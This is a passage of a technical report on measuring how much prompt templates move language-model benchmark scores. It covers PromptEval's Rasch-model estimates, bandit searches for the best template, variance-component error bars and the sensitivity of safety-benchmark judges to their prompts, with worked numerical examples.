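The other two tests give some support to the argument about scoring. On SQuAD, where the model must find an answer in a Wikipedia passage, GPT-4.1-Nano's score fell 5.3 points with synonyms under exact matching, but only 2.1 under a measure that gives partial credit for paraphrased answers. Partial credit tends to shrink any difference, so this comparison probably overstates the effect of rigid matching. On a clinical test with free-text answers graded by a model, synonyms lowered scores by an average of 1.25 points out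 of 50.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, compared 50 open models under five templates that differed in details such as capital letters and separators. They measured changes inside the model's calculation, which can occur even when its answer stays the same. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, and let $v = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The researchers hide some words of the question and see how $v$ changes. For two words $a$ and $b$, the interaction is what the pair contributes beyond the two words separately:

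$$I_{ab} = v(a,b) - v(a) - v(b) + v(\varnothing)$$

Here $v(a)$ is the value when only $a$ is visible, and $v(\varnothing)$ is the value when both words are hidden. The same idea extends to larger groups of words. The researchers calculate each interaction under two templates, giving $I$ and $I'$, and divide the change by the average size:

$$\frac{|I - I'|}{(|I| + |I'|)/2}$$

The result is 0 if the interaction stays the same and 2 if it changes sign. In a question about which animal does not lay eggs, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" went from 0.62 to 0.61, which gives about 0.03. The interaction among "not", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06, which gives 2. The models' average results over the stronger interactions were between 1.27 and 1.75.

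Those values are high on a scale that ends at 2, but they don't mean that accuracy changes much between templates. Most of the stronger interactions were unstable even when the model gave the same answer. The measure also depends on the probability of a single answer token, so the objection to log-likelihood scoring also applies here. The study is more useful for comparing models. Instruction-tuned models were less sensitive than untuned ones, and larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones in the same series. Solved examples also reduced sensitivity, and for most models the first example made the largest difference.

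An evaluator testing a large, instruction-tuned model can therefore expect a smaller spread than the 2023 studies reported, if the scoring is sound. These results don't establish whether the scoring is sound on a new test.

### Diagnosing the spread on a new test

An evaluator can estimate how far the template moves the score with a few templates and about 100 items. The templates should differ in ways that might cause scoring errors. For example, one could ask for a single letter, another could ask for a full sentence, a third could number the options, and a fourth could allow reasoning before the answer. The evaluator runs every template on the same items, saves the complete replies, and sorts them into right, wrong and unparsed, where unparsed means the script can't find a valid answer in the reply.

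The evaluator should next read all the unparsed replies, a sample of those marked wrong, and a few of those marked right. Replies marked wrong need checking because a script can also extract the wrong letter from a correct reply. The evaluator then repairs the grading rule, or uses a model to grade the replies and checks some of its grades by hand, and regrades every reply under every template. Repairing the rule only for the template with the worst score would favour that template.

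Here is an invented result for 100 items.

| Template | Marked right | Marked wrong | Unparsed | Right after regrading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single letter | 71 | 27 | 2 | 72 |
| Numbered options | 68 | 28 | 4 | 71 |
| Full sentence | 41 | 19 | 40 | 69 |
| Reasoning first | 55 | 43 | 2 | 56 |

Regrading narrows the spread from 30 points (41% to 71%) to 16 points (56% to 72%). The model did almost as well with the full-sentence template as with the best one, though the full-sentence template had originally scored the lowest by far. The reasoning template had few unparsed replies and gained only one point, so its low score needs another explanation. The model may have run out of space before it finished reasoning and guessed a letter. If the evaluator finds this, they should raise the length limit and run the template again.

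Accuracy calculated on only the parsed replies would be far too high if the model tended to ramble on questions it could not answer. For the full-sentence template, this accuracy is 41 out of 60, or 68%, which happens to be close to the regraded score. Refusals and replies that stop halfway need their own count because they contain no answer to regrade and may show that the model needs a different prompt or different settings.

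Whether an unparsed answer should count as a failure depends on who will use the model. If a company's software has to parse the reply, a correct answer in the wrong form is a failure, and the original 41% may be the relevant score. Someone seeking help with a weapon will read the reply themselves and will not care about its form, so evaluators should use the regraded scores for a safety test.

The remaining 16 points could be partly luck. To check, the evaluator counts the items on which the best and worst templates disagree. Suppose the model got 22 items right only with the single-letter template and 6 right only with the reasoning template. If the two templates were equally good, each of these 28 items would be equally likely to fall in either group, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √28, or about 5.3. The actual difference is 16, or about three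 standard deviations. This overstates the evidence somewhat, because the evaluator picked the best and worst templates after seeing the scores. Running the same two templates on 100 new items would give a fairer estimate of the gap.

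## Estimating the distribution of scores from a small number of runs

Scoring the developer's 200-item test under all 100 templates takes 20,000 runs, and the developer has to pay for them again for each new model. PromptEval, which Polo and colleagues designed for this problem, runs the model on a small share of the template-item pairs and predicts the results of the rest. Estimates from so few runs can make the distribution look wider or narrower than it is, and either error can move the estimated 95% quantile across a safety threshold.

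### Why plain averages exaggerate the spread

Suppose the developer can make 1,600 runs, or 8% of the table, and divides them evenly among the 100 templates, so that each gets 16 items. The obvious estimate of a template's score is the share of its 16 items that the model got right. For a template whose true score is 52%, this share has a standard deviation of √(0.52 × 0.48 / 16), or 12.5 points, which drops to about 12 because the 16 items come from a test of only 200.

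The true template scores in the example have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the sampling noise has a standard deviation of 12. The noise is independent of the true scores, so the variances add, and the 100 apparent scores have a standard deviation of √(12² + 4²), or about 12.6 points. Their 95% quantile is about 52 + 1.645 × 12.6, or 73%, while the true quantile is 58.6%. Roughly a quarter of the 100 templates appear to exceed the 60% threshold, but only about two do.

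The mean doesn't have this problem, because the errors of individual templates cancel out. All 1,600 runs contribute to it, and its standard error is at most √(0.52 × 0.48 / 1,600), or about 1.25 points. An evaluator who only wants average performance over the pool can spread the runs thinly across templates and average them, without using the rest of PromptEval. The problem affects quantiles far from the middle, which are the ones that matter for a test of dangerous capability.

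### Filling in the missing runs

PromptEval starts from a pool that the evaluator supplies and chooses which template-item pairs to run by two-way balanced sampling. At each step, it randomly picks one of the templates with the fewest runs so far, then randomly picks one of the least-used items not yet paired with that template. With 1,600 runs, every template is paired with 16 items and every item with about eight templates. Picking pairs purely at random would probably leave a few templates with fewer than ten items.

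The next step fits a formula to the results. The simplest version is the Rasch model, which the Danish statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960 for educational tests:

$$P(Y_{ij} = 1) = \sigma(\theta_i - \beta_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

In educational testing, $\theta_i$ is a pupil's ability and $\beta_j$ is the difficulty of a question. PromptEval replaces pupils with templates, so $\theta_i$ measures how well template $i$ works with the single language model being tested. The function $\sigma$ converts the difference $\theta_i - \beta_j$ into a probability.

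| | Easy item (β = −2) | Hard item (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary template (θ = 0) | 88% | 12% |
| Better template (θ = 0.5) | 92% | 18% |

Nobody knows these parameters in advance. PromptEval chooses the values that make the observed results most probable, by maximising the log-likelihood over the set $\mathcal{E}$ of pairs that it has run:

$$\sum_{(i,j) \in \mathcal{E}} \Big[ Y_{ij} \log \sigma(\theta_i - \beta_j) + (1 - Y_{ij}) \log\big(1 - \sigma(\theta_i - \beta_j)\big) \Big]$$

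This is an ordinary logistic regression, and Polo and colleagues report that a laptop fits it in a few seconds.

The formula helps because some templates are tested on easier items than others. Suppose the test has 100 easy items and 100 hard ones, as in the table, and an ordinary template is tested on 12 easy items and 4 hard ones. The model will get about 11 of the 16 right, or 69%, although it would score 50% on the whole test with the same template. The model has also answered those 16 items under other templates, and those results show that most of the 16 are easy. Statisticians call it *borrowing strength* to use results from other templates to improve the estimate for this one.

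PromptEval then estimates each template's score by adding the real results to the predictions for the unseen items:

$$\hat{S}_i = \frac{1}{J}\left[\sum_{j\ \text{seen}} Y_{ij} + \sum_{j\ \text{unseen}} \sigma(\hat\theta_i - \hat\beta_j)\right]$$

For the lucky template, the real results contribute 11 correct answers. The 88 unseen easy items contribute 88 × 0.88, or about 77.5, and the 96 unseen hard ones contribute 96 × 0.12, or about 11.5. The total is 100 out of 200, so the estimate is 50%. PromptEval then sorts the 100 estimated scores to find the quantiles. The 95% quantile is the 95th score from the bottom.

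### Sharing information between similar templates

Correcting for easy and hard items removes only part of the noise. In the example, each answer has a remaining variance of 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.105, so the error in a template's score from 16 answers is √(0.105 / 16), or about 8 points. This is still twice the true standard deviation.

PromptEval can reduce the noise further by describing each template with features $x_i$, such as whether it contains a colon or how many line breaks it has. Each template's parameter is then a weighted sum of its features, $\theta_i = \psi^\top x_i$, so the regression estimates one weight per feature instead of one parameter per template. If ten weights described the templates perfectly, the error for a typical template would fall to roughly √(10 × 0.105 / 1,600), or 2.6 points.

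Polo and colleagues tried three sources of features for the templates. The first was a hand-written list that included capital letters, special characters and line breaks. The second was an embedding, a list of numbers from a small language model that represents a text's meaning, which they shortened to 25 numbers per template. For the third, they trained the embedding model further on results from other language models, so that templates with similar effects on those models would get similar numbers.

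Features also create the opposite risk. If two templates have the same features, the formula gives them the same $\theta$, even if their wording affects the model differently. Suppose the strongest template in the pool, written by an expert, really scores 66% but has the features of an average one. Its estimate will combine real results on 8% of the items with average predictions on the other 92%, which gives about 0.08 × 66 + 0.92 × 52, or 53%. The upper tail of the estimated distribution will then be missing the score that an attacker would most like to find.

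Some smoothing of this kind is hard to avoid, even without features. When an apparent score is mostly noise, the best guess at the true score is much closer to the mean. In the example, variation in the true scores accounts for 4² / (4² + 12²), or 10%, of the variance in the plain averages. The guess with the smallest expected error therefore moves each average 90% of the way back to 52%, so an apparent 73% becomes 54%. Each guess is sensible for its own template, but the 100 guesses together vary far less than the true scores. Polo and colleagues chose their estimator because it approximates the best guess for each template, so it may also understate the tail.

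The table gives approximate results for different ways of using the same 1,600 runs in the example.

| Estimate of each template's score | Standard deviation across templates | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| True scores, from all 20,000 runs | 4 points | 58.6% |
| Plain average of 16 items | 12.6 points | 73% |
| Corrected for item difficulty | 9 points | 67% |
| Ten features that explain every difference | 4.8 points | 60% |
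| Plain average moved towards the mean | 1.3 points | 54% |

Even with perfect features, the estimate equals the threshold, although the true quantile is below it. Features that miss much of what makes a template good would bring the estimate back down, possibly to about the right value, but only because two errors cancel.

### Accuracy against complete tables

Polo and colleagues tested PromptEval on complete tables of results, so they could compare its estimates with the true quantiles. They used their own MMLU runs and two sets of results from Mizrahi and colleagues. The BIG-bench Hard results cover 15 difficult reasoning tasks, with 11 models and between 136 and 188 templates per task. The LMentry results cover ten word puzzles, with 16 models and between 226 and 259 templates per task. For each task and model, they gave PromptEval only 200, 400, 800 or 1,600 runs from the table, and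 repeated this with five random draws.

They measured the error in individual quantiles and the average error over all of them. They calculated the average by sorting the true and estimated scores separately and taking the mean gap between scores of the same rank. Even the basic Rasch version had much smaller errors than simple averaging on all three benchmarks. Versions with features did best overall, though the hand-written features worked badly on LMentry. The standard embeddings worked well on all three benchmarks. Specially trained embeddings were somewhat better for extreme quantiles on MMLU when there were few runs, but they needed results from many other models, 70 hours of training and about 350 more hours to find good settings.

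About 200 runs were enough to estimate the median accurately, in most cases less than a hundredth of the runs needed to fill the full table. Estimating extreme quantiles took more runs. The paper's overall claim is that PromptEval gives accurate estimates with as many runs as two to four ordinary single-template evaluations, or roughly 500 to 1,000 runs for an MMLU subject of about 250 items.

The result for the median is less impressive than it sounds, because the tests compared the method only with plain averaging, which is easy to beat. With 100 templates, 200 runs give each template only two items, so each template's average can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and the quantiles of these averages are bound to be poor estimates. When the distribution is roughly symmetric, an evaluator could instead estimate the median by averaging all 200 results together, with a standard error of about 3.5 points.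 The results for the 95% quantile are better evidence that the method recovers the shape of the distribution.

When Polo and colleagues kept only a fifth of the templates, PromptEval still beat plain averaging, but by less. This makes sense, because the same number of runs then gives each template five times as many items. They also recommend more runs for longer tests, because the errors were larger on the MMLU subjects with the most items.

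Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the Rasch version in a harder setting in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. They used PromptEval to estimate the score of the best prompt on shortlists that an automatic tuner had produced for eleven small open models on mathematics questions. They compared this with a weighted average over each list. PromptEval's estimates were on average about 8 points below the reference when it used 5% of the cells, about 5 points below with 10%, and between 1.3 and 2 points above with 20% or more.

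The small positive errors come mostly from the reference value. It gives a prompt with a ten-point lead only about 10% more weight than its rival, so it is close to a plain average of the shortlist, which the best prompt should exceed. The large negative errors are more worrying. Smoothing could bring the estimate for the best prompt down to the average, but not 8 points below it, so the fitted overall level must have been wrong. Too few runs per item may be the cause. With a shortlist of ten prompts, for example, evaluating 5% of the cells gives an average of half a run per item. Evaluators should therefore check the number of runs per template and per item rather than rely on the percentage of the table evaluated.

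These tests don't cover recent frontier models. Results on larger instruction-tuned models suggest that frontier models are less sensitive to the template. If so, the true scores will be closer together while the noise from 16 items stays the same, and plain averages will exaggerate the spread even more.

### What the consistency theorem requires

Polo and colleagues proved that PromptEval's quantile estimates approach the true quantiles as the numbers of templates and items both grow without limit, and that the average error over all quantiles also goes to zero. The theorem covers versions in which $\theta$ and $\beta$ are weighted sums of features, including the Rasch model, and it holds under three conditions.

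The features must stay within fixed bounds, which is easy to ensure. Every template must have the same number of unseen items, and that number must grow faster than the logarithm of the number of templates. Balanced sampling roughly achieves this when there are few runs, because most items remain unseen. The results must also be independent draws from the formula with some true set of parameters, and the fit must recover those parameters as the data grow. Nearly all problems in practice involve this last condition.

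Under the formula, a template that is better than another on one item is better on all of them. This is probably false for templates that differ in more than layout. An instruction to reason step by step may help with calculations but not with questions of fact. The MMLU data show a similar problem, since the best templates differed between subjects. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Kendall's $W$ between the template rankings for each subject was only 0.10. Fitting each subject separately, as Polo and colleagues did, avoids some of this problem, but templates may also interact with items within a subject.

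A more flexible formula can represent part of the interaction. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses one to study language models that grade other models' answers. Each variant of the grading prompt has its own thresholds and its own slope, which determines how sharply the grades respond to the quality of the answer. The formula can therefore represent a prompt that separates good answers from bad ones more clearly without raising all the grades. This formula needs at least one more parameter per prompt, which is a lot to estimate from 16 items.

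Estimating scores from template features is unreliable if similar templates don't have similar scores. On MMLU, Polo and colleagues found no significant correlation between the number of features in which two templates differed and the gap in their accuracy. For two of the three models they show, Gemma-7B and Merlinite-7B, templates with fewer differences seemed to have somewhat closer scores. This is weak evidence for estimating a template's score from the scores of similarly formatted templates.

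The standard results that guarantee a good fit assume a fixed number of parameters, but every version tested gave each item its own $\beta$, so the number of parameters grew with the number of items. Independence is also doubtful when two templates differ by a single space, because the model will often make the same mistake under both.

Even if all the conditions held, the theorem would not give an error bar for an estimate from 1,600 runs. An evaluator can check the estimate by completing a few rows of the table. In the example, finishing the five templates with the highest estimates and five others chosen at random takes another 1,840 runs. If the top five score well below their estimates, the upper tail of the estimated distribution is too long. If one of the random five scores far above its estimate, the formula is giving good templates low estimates.

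### Finding the best template in a pool

Sometimes the evaluator only wants to find the best template and doesn't need the distribution. Running the same number of items under every template then wastes most of the evaluations on bad templates. Researchers treat this search as a bandit problem, where the goal is to find the best of several options with a limited number of trials.

A common solution is to eliminate templates in rounds. With 100 templates and 1,600 runs, the evaluator could hold seven rounds of about 230 runs and drop the lower-scoring half after each. In the last round, two templates remain and each gets about a hundred more items. The first round is the least reliable because each template gets only two items, so the best one could easily be eliminated. PromptEval reduces this risk by ranking the templates on estimated scores, which use all the results so far, instead of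 their raw averages.

Polo and colleagues compared PromptEval with TRIPLE-GSE, an earlier elimination method that predicts each template's performance from its features. They measured regret, the best template's score minus the chosen one's. PromptEval had lower regret on all three benchmarks with every type of feature, including when TRIPLE-GSE used a small neural network for its predictions.

Later methods also fill in missing cells to speed up the search. *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation* (2024) combines a bandit with low-rank factorisation, which describes each candidate and each item by several numbers instead of one and predicts a cell from their products, so a candidate can be strong on one kind of item and weak on another. *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (2026) searches for prompts that do well on several criteria at once. With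 30 candidate prompts for summarising news articles with Gemma-7B, the better of its two methods beat an even division of runs at every budget, but only by 2% to 4% on a combined quality measure.

Biased predictions can lead such a search to the wrong winner. Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano (2026) add a correction in *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization*. Each time their algorithm runs a new item, it subtracts the prediction from the real result and multiplies the difference by the number of unseen items. If a candidate has 184 unseen items and the predictions are too high by 0.1 on average, the correction averages −18.4, which cancels the total excess. A single correction is very noisy, so the algorithm averages many and gives the predictions less weight when they turn out to be uninformative.

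The candidates were language models, not templates, but the same arithmetic applies to any rows of a table. The method needed up to 46% fewer runs than a standard bandit to find the best model 95% of the time. It would not fix PromptEval's quantiles, though, because an estimate that is right on average can still be noisy, and noise spreads the quantiles of 100 estimates too far apart, just as it does with plain averages.

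All these searches choose among templates already in the pool, so they can't find a better one that nobody has written. Polo and colleagues acknowledge this and mention, as a possible extension, methods that write new prompts based on the successful ones. The best template also often differs between models. When Sadrieh compared models to choose templates for training, the models had the same single best template on only about 30% of datasets. The evaluator should therefore expect to repeat the search for each new model.

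### Building the pool

PromptEval users still face a difficult choice, but of a set of templates instead of a single one, as Polo and colleagues acknowledge when they discuss the method's limits. The simplest way to build the set is with a formatting grammar like the one Sclar and colleagues wrote, an approach Polo and colleagues used for MMLU. This is easy to do and can't change the meaning of the question much, and the grammar also supplies the features that PromptEval uses.

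The grammar used to generate templates determines how much weight each kind of variation gets. For example, four separators, five kinds of spacing and five styles of label make 100 templates, all with the same instruction. A grammar can also produce templates that nobody would write. In the MMLU study, the top-ranked template for the models with the most consistent preferences put a comma after almost every word of its opening line.

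Paraphrasing with a language model varies the wording instead. To study how sensitive a grading model is to its own instructions, Polo and colleagues had ChatGPT write 10,000 versions of a grading prompt and then deleted those that were too similar, leaving 100. Four models with similar abilities changed places in the ranking under 36% of these prompts. Deleting near-duplicates makes the pool more varied, but it also gives unusual phrasings the same weight as common ones. Equal weighting suits a study of how much wording can matter, but an estimate of what users will experience should probably include the common phrasings more often.

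A person then needs to read the pool, which takes little time for 100 templates, mainly to find any that have changed the task, for example by dropping a condition or giving away the answer. Such templates can end up at the very top or bottom of the distribution, so they affect the extreme quantiles most. Clumsy templates that keep the task intact should stay if the score is supposed to cover careless users. The evaluator should publish the final pool along with the discarded templates and the reasons for discarding them. More runs make the estimate for that pool more precise, but they don't bring the pool closer to what users or attackers would write.

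### Running the whole test under random templates

An evaluator can draw a few templates at random and run each one on every item instead of using PromptEval's formula. *SEAM* (Lior, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) builds this into a benchmark for tasks that involve several documents, such as summarising news coverage of one event. For each run, the program randomly chooses one of 20 paraphrases of the instruction, three solved examples, up to 100 items, and the order of the documents and examples. The researchers tested every model on the same ten randomly generated versions of the benchmark.

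Varying all the arbitrary choices at once gives a fair estimate of how much a published result might change if someone repeated the study with different ones, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt. On a test with right and wrong answers, drawing 100 new items for each run would produce a standard deviation of up to 5 percentage points between runs, even if the prompt's wording had no effect on the model.

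Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, asked how many random prompt versions an evaluator needs. In their method, the evaluator first runs a cheap reference model on many versions, 100 in their experiment. The evaluator then draws many smaller sets from those results and finds the smallest set size at which the mean and variance are nearly always close to the values for all 100. They suggest a tolerance of 0.01, which is one percentage point for the mean, with at most 10% of sets falling outside it.

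If template scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, estimating only their mean to within 1 point takes about (1.645 × 4 / 1)², or 43, templates, which is 8,600 runs on the 200-item test. The required number of templates differed between benchmarks and models. The number required for Llama-3.1-8B was a safe upper limit for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, so a small model from the same family may be a good enough reference.

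The researchers applied the recipe to five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-3, and found that the score distributions often overlapped enough that a different prompt could have changed which model came first. They also criticised PromptEval for assuming that every answer is either right or wrong, which limits its use for tasks such as summarising. However, Polo and colleagues suggest handling scores between 0 and 1 with either a different formula or a cutoff that turns each score into a pass or a fail. In their study of grading prompts, they used a cutoff of one half to fit the formula.

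With 1,600 runs, the developer in the example could run eight random templates on the whole test. The eight scores would have no sampling noise for this test, and their mean would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, making it nearly as precise as the mean from runs spread thinly over many templates. The scores would also give a usable estimate of the standard deviation across templates. If the developer assumes a normal distribution, the resulting estimate of the 95% quantile has a standard error of a little over 2 points.

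When runs are spread thinly across templates, the developer needs a formula to separate the true variance from the noise. In principle, the developer could subtract the noise variance of 144 from the observed variance of 160 to get the true variance of 16. But with 100 templates, the observed variance is itself uncertain by about 23, so the estimate could easily be negative. At this budget, any information PromptEval adds about the tail depends heavily on the features it uses.

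A sample of eight templates will include none from the top 5% of the pool about two times in three. If a few templates in the upper tail are unusually effective, a normal curve fitted to the other scores will miss them. A developer worried about this could use PromptEval to pick promising templates from all 100 and then run those on the full test.

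## Adding template variance to the error bar

Most published scores come from a single template, and evaluators usually calculate any error bar from the items alone. Suppose the developer in the example had run one randomly chosen template on its 200 items and scored 52%. The usual standard error is √(0.52 × 0.48 / 200), or about 3.5 points. This estimates how much the score would vary if the developer kept the template and replaced the items with 200 similar ones. Because all 200 results come from the same template, they can't be used to estimate how much the score would vary with a different one.

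The template scores in the example have a standard deviation of 4 points. The two errors are independent, so their variances add, and the standard error for average performance over the pool is √(3.5² + 4²), or about 5.3 points. A 95% interval then extends about 10.5 points on either side of the score instead of 7.

Adding items reduces only the first part. The table assumes all 4 points would remain on a longer test. Its last column shows how often a 95% interval calculated from items alone would contain the true average.

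| Items | Templates | Standard error from items alone | Standard error including templates | Item-only intervals that contain the true average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 3.5 points | 5.3 points | 81% |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1.1 points | 4.2 points | 40% |
| 200 | 10 | 3.5 points | 3.75 points | 93% |
| 2,000 | 10 | 1.1 points | 1.7 points | 81% |

With only one template, testing ten times as many items makes the score slightly more accurate but the error bar much more misleading. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found the same pattern in a simulation that also varied the grading model and the temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are. As the number of items grew, intervals based only on item variance went from containing the true value 42% of the time to 7% of the time.

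### The four sources of error

Let $N$ be the number of items, $V$ the number of templates and $R$ the number of times the evaluator repeats each template-item pair. A simplified version of Messing's formula for the variance of an average score is

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{template}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}\times\text{template}}}{NV} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}}{NVR}$$

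Each $\sigma^2$ is a *variance component*, the part of the variation in results that comes from one source. The first comes from differences in item difficulty, and the second from templates that raise or lower the score on the whole test. The third, the interaction, comes from templates that help on some items and hurt on others. The last comes from different replies to an identical prompt. Only the template component is not divided by $N$, so its contribution to the error shrinks only with more templates.

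The calculations above leave out the last two terms, so some of the 4 points may come from interactions, which would average out over more items. The MMLU results suggest that this is common, since changing the template moved scores by about ten points within a subject but very little over the whole test. An evaluator who counts all of that movement as template variance will make the error bar on a long test too wide.

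The standard error of 3.75 points for ten templates may also be too high. The variance of a single result, 0.52 × 0.48, covers all sources of variation, including interactions and repeats. If interactions and repeats account for half of that variance, running ten templates on every item divides that half by ten, and the standard error falls to about 2.9 points.

### From a pilot to a design

Messing calls this accounting *total evaluation error*. The evaluator runs a small pilot, estimates the variance components, and uses the formula to predict the standard error of any larger design. The approach adapts generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for tests of people. *Reliability*, a chapter in a Stanford textbook on AI measurement, also applies the theory to language models.

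The estimates come from a mixed-effects model, a regression that treats some factors as random draws and others as fixed choices. With $i$ for the template and $j$ for the item, as before, and $r$ for the repeat, a basic version is

$$Y_{ijr} = \mu + t_i + q_j + (tq)_{ij} + e_{ijr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $t_i$ the effect of the template, $q_j$ the effect of the item, $(tq)_{ij}$ their interaction, and $e_{ijr}$ the remaining noise. The software estimates the variance of each term. Messing's full version adds the temperature, the language model, and the interactions between pairs of factors. It treats the temperature and the language model as fixed because a researcher picks them deliberately.

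In effect, the software subtracts the noise from the observed variance of the template scores. Suppose the template scores in a pilot of 30 items have a variance of 36 squared points, and the noise in individual results has a variance of 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale. The noise then contributes 0.05 / 30, or about 17 squared points. The remaining 19 is the template component, which has a standard deviation of about 4.4 points.

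For a pilot, Messing recommends at least 30 items, three templates and five repeats, or 450 runs. This is enough to identify a dominant source of error, but three templates are too few to estimate template variance precisely. Even if the pilot measured their scores perfectly and found a standard deviation of 4 points, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation would run from about 2 to 25 points. Messing reports that the estimate of prompt sensitivity has a bias below 4%, but this only means that errors cancel over many pilots, and a developer runs just one. The same 450 runs could cover 15 templates with one repeat each, which would narrow the interval to roughly 3 to 6 points. The developer could still estimate the template component, but could no longer separate interactions from repeat noise.

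Messing acknowledges that with three templates, the final 95% intervals contain the true value only 80% to 90% of the time, and suggests using a parametric bootstrap instead. This method simulates many new datasets from the fitted model and uses the variation between them to set the interval.

The formula is most useful for deciding how to allocate a fixed number of runs. Using the example's variances and ignoring interactions and repeats, the developer could compare several ways to divide 2,000 runs.

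| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 2,000 items, 1 template | 4.2 points |
| 500 items, 4 templates | 3.0 points |
| 200 items, 10 templates | 3.75 points |

The middle design is the best of the three, but the developer would need to write 300 more items. With only 200 items available, the money is better spent on extra templates.

Messing applied the method to a safety test in which language models judged 141 responses from other models as safe or unsafe. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Adding more prompts and repeats, at 120 times the cost, would reduce it by only another 3%. In the safety test and another application, which rated the political ideology of responses, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so correct error bars would be about two to three times as wide. In the safety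 test, though, most of the missing variance came from the judges rather than the prompt.

### A small share of variance can still matter

In Messing's results on 200 MMLU questions, terms involving the prompt accounted for only 2.7% of the variance. With one faulty prompt variant left in the data, their share rose to about 70%. Because a single broken template can dominate the estimate, evaluators should repair faulty templates before fitting the model.

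The template's small share of the variance, 2.7%, does not mean an evaluator can ignore it, because that is a share of the variance of individual results, which vary a great deal since each is 0 or 1. Averaging the results into a test score removes most of the variation between items but none of the template's main effect. In the example, the template component is 0.04², or 0.0016, and an individual result has a variance of about 0.25. The template therefore accounts for about 0.6% of the variance of a result, yet it raises the standard error of the score from 3.5 to 5.3 points.

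In Messing's MMLU figures, items contributed 43.4% of the variance and the prompt's main effect contributed 0.5%. By the same arithmetic, with one prompt and about 87 items, the prompt and the items would contribute equally to the error. On a longer test, the prompt would contribute more than the items.

Messing's simulation on the same data suggests a milder problem. Intervals that left out prompt variance still contained the true accuracy 91% to 93% of the time. Intervals from the full formula contained it at least 98% of the time, so they were somewhat too wide. Designs with several prompts halved the error at the same cost, but the usual single-prompt design could not improve once it had used all 200 questions. An evaluator who could add more questions would gain less from extra prompts.

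### Statistical models with no template term

Other recent methods improve the error bar without accounting for the template. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), a NIST report also known as AI 800-3, separates *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the exact items in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on all similar items the test might have contained. An evaluator who wants only benchmark accuracy can leave out the error from sampling items, because the items are fixed.

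A similar distinction applies to templates. The table gives the standard error of a single-template score in the example for four different claims, ignoring repeat noise.

| Claim | These 200 items | All similar items |
|---|---|---|
| Performance with this template | 0 | 3.5 points |
| Average performance over the pool | 4 points | 5.3 points |

Keller and colleagues estimated generalized accuracy for 22 frontier models on three benchmarks with a generalized linear mixed model, which resembles Messing's but predicts the log odds of a correct answer. The mixed model splits the variance into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares two tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. On questions about small tables of data, the models were more consistent on each question but varied more between questions than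 on logical fallacies. More questions would therefore help most on the first task, while repeats would be more useful on the second. A template that stays the same affects every question and every repeat, so neither component measures how much a different template would have changed the score.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025), a software framework from AISI, handles tests with several levels, such as repeats within items and items within subjects. It uses partial pooling, which moves the estimate for a group with little data towards the average of similar groups. In the paper's example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding items and 84% on 6,768 reasoning items. A plain average over all items would be about 78%, because most test reasoning, but the hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two domains.

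Luettgau and colleagues name prompts as a further source of variation that evaluators could model, but this example has no term for them. Adding one is straightforward in principle:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p_{ij}) = \text{domain}_j + t_i, \qquad t_i \sim \mathrm{Normal}(0, \sigma_t)$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability of a correct answer to item $j$ under template $i$, and $\text{domain}_j$ is the average for that item's domain. The evaluator has to run several templates to estimate $\sigma_t$, because a high score on a single template could come from either a good template or a capable language model.

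Because the method is Bayesian, it gives a probability that performance exceeds a threshold. Luettgau and colleagues argue that this is more useful than setting a threshold of 25% and treating 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as dangerous. In this report's running example, with little prior information, the probability that average performance exceeds 60% is about 1% when the error bar includes only variance across items, and about 7% when it also includes variance across templates.

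In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) use "prompts" to mean test items, not templates. They are concerned that many items are near-duplicates. They embed each item, group items with similar meanings, and assume that the model has the same probability of success on every item in a group. They estimate the number of groups from the data.

They tried this on four sets of attacks from Garak, a tool for finding security weaknesses in language models, and found that standard methods overstated the number of independent items by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. With a factor of 5.6, the developer's 200 items would count as only about 36 independent ones, and the item error would rise from 3.5 to about 8.4 points. The two models tested had only 2.8 billion parameters each, but the duplication comes mainly from the tests and could affect larger models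 too.

Their intervals are nevertheless often narrower than the standard ones. For the model Mamba on one set of attacks, the estimated success rate changed from 31% (interval 22% to 40%) to 26% (interval 24% to 28%). The method averages over the groups in the test without treating them as a sample from a wider set of possible attacks. The result is therefore closer to benchmark accuracy than to generalized accuracy, and it applies only to the template used.

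### The grader's own template

When a language model grades the replies, the evaluator has to write a second template for this judge. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, tested how much the judge prompt affects a safety score. Six models each replied once to each of 400 harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the same replies under 12 prompts, all with the same definition of harm. Half the prompts told the judge to examine each claim separately, and the other half asked for an overall verdict. Half of each group also gave the judge the role of an expert. Zhang wrote three versions of each combination.

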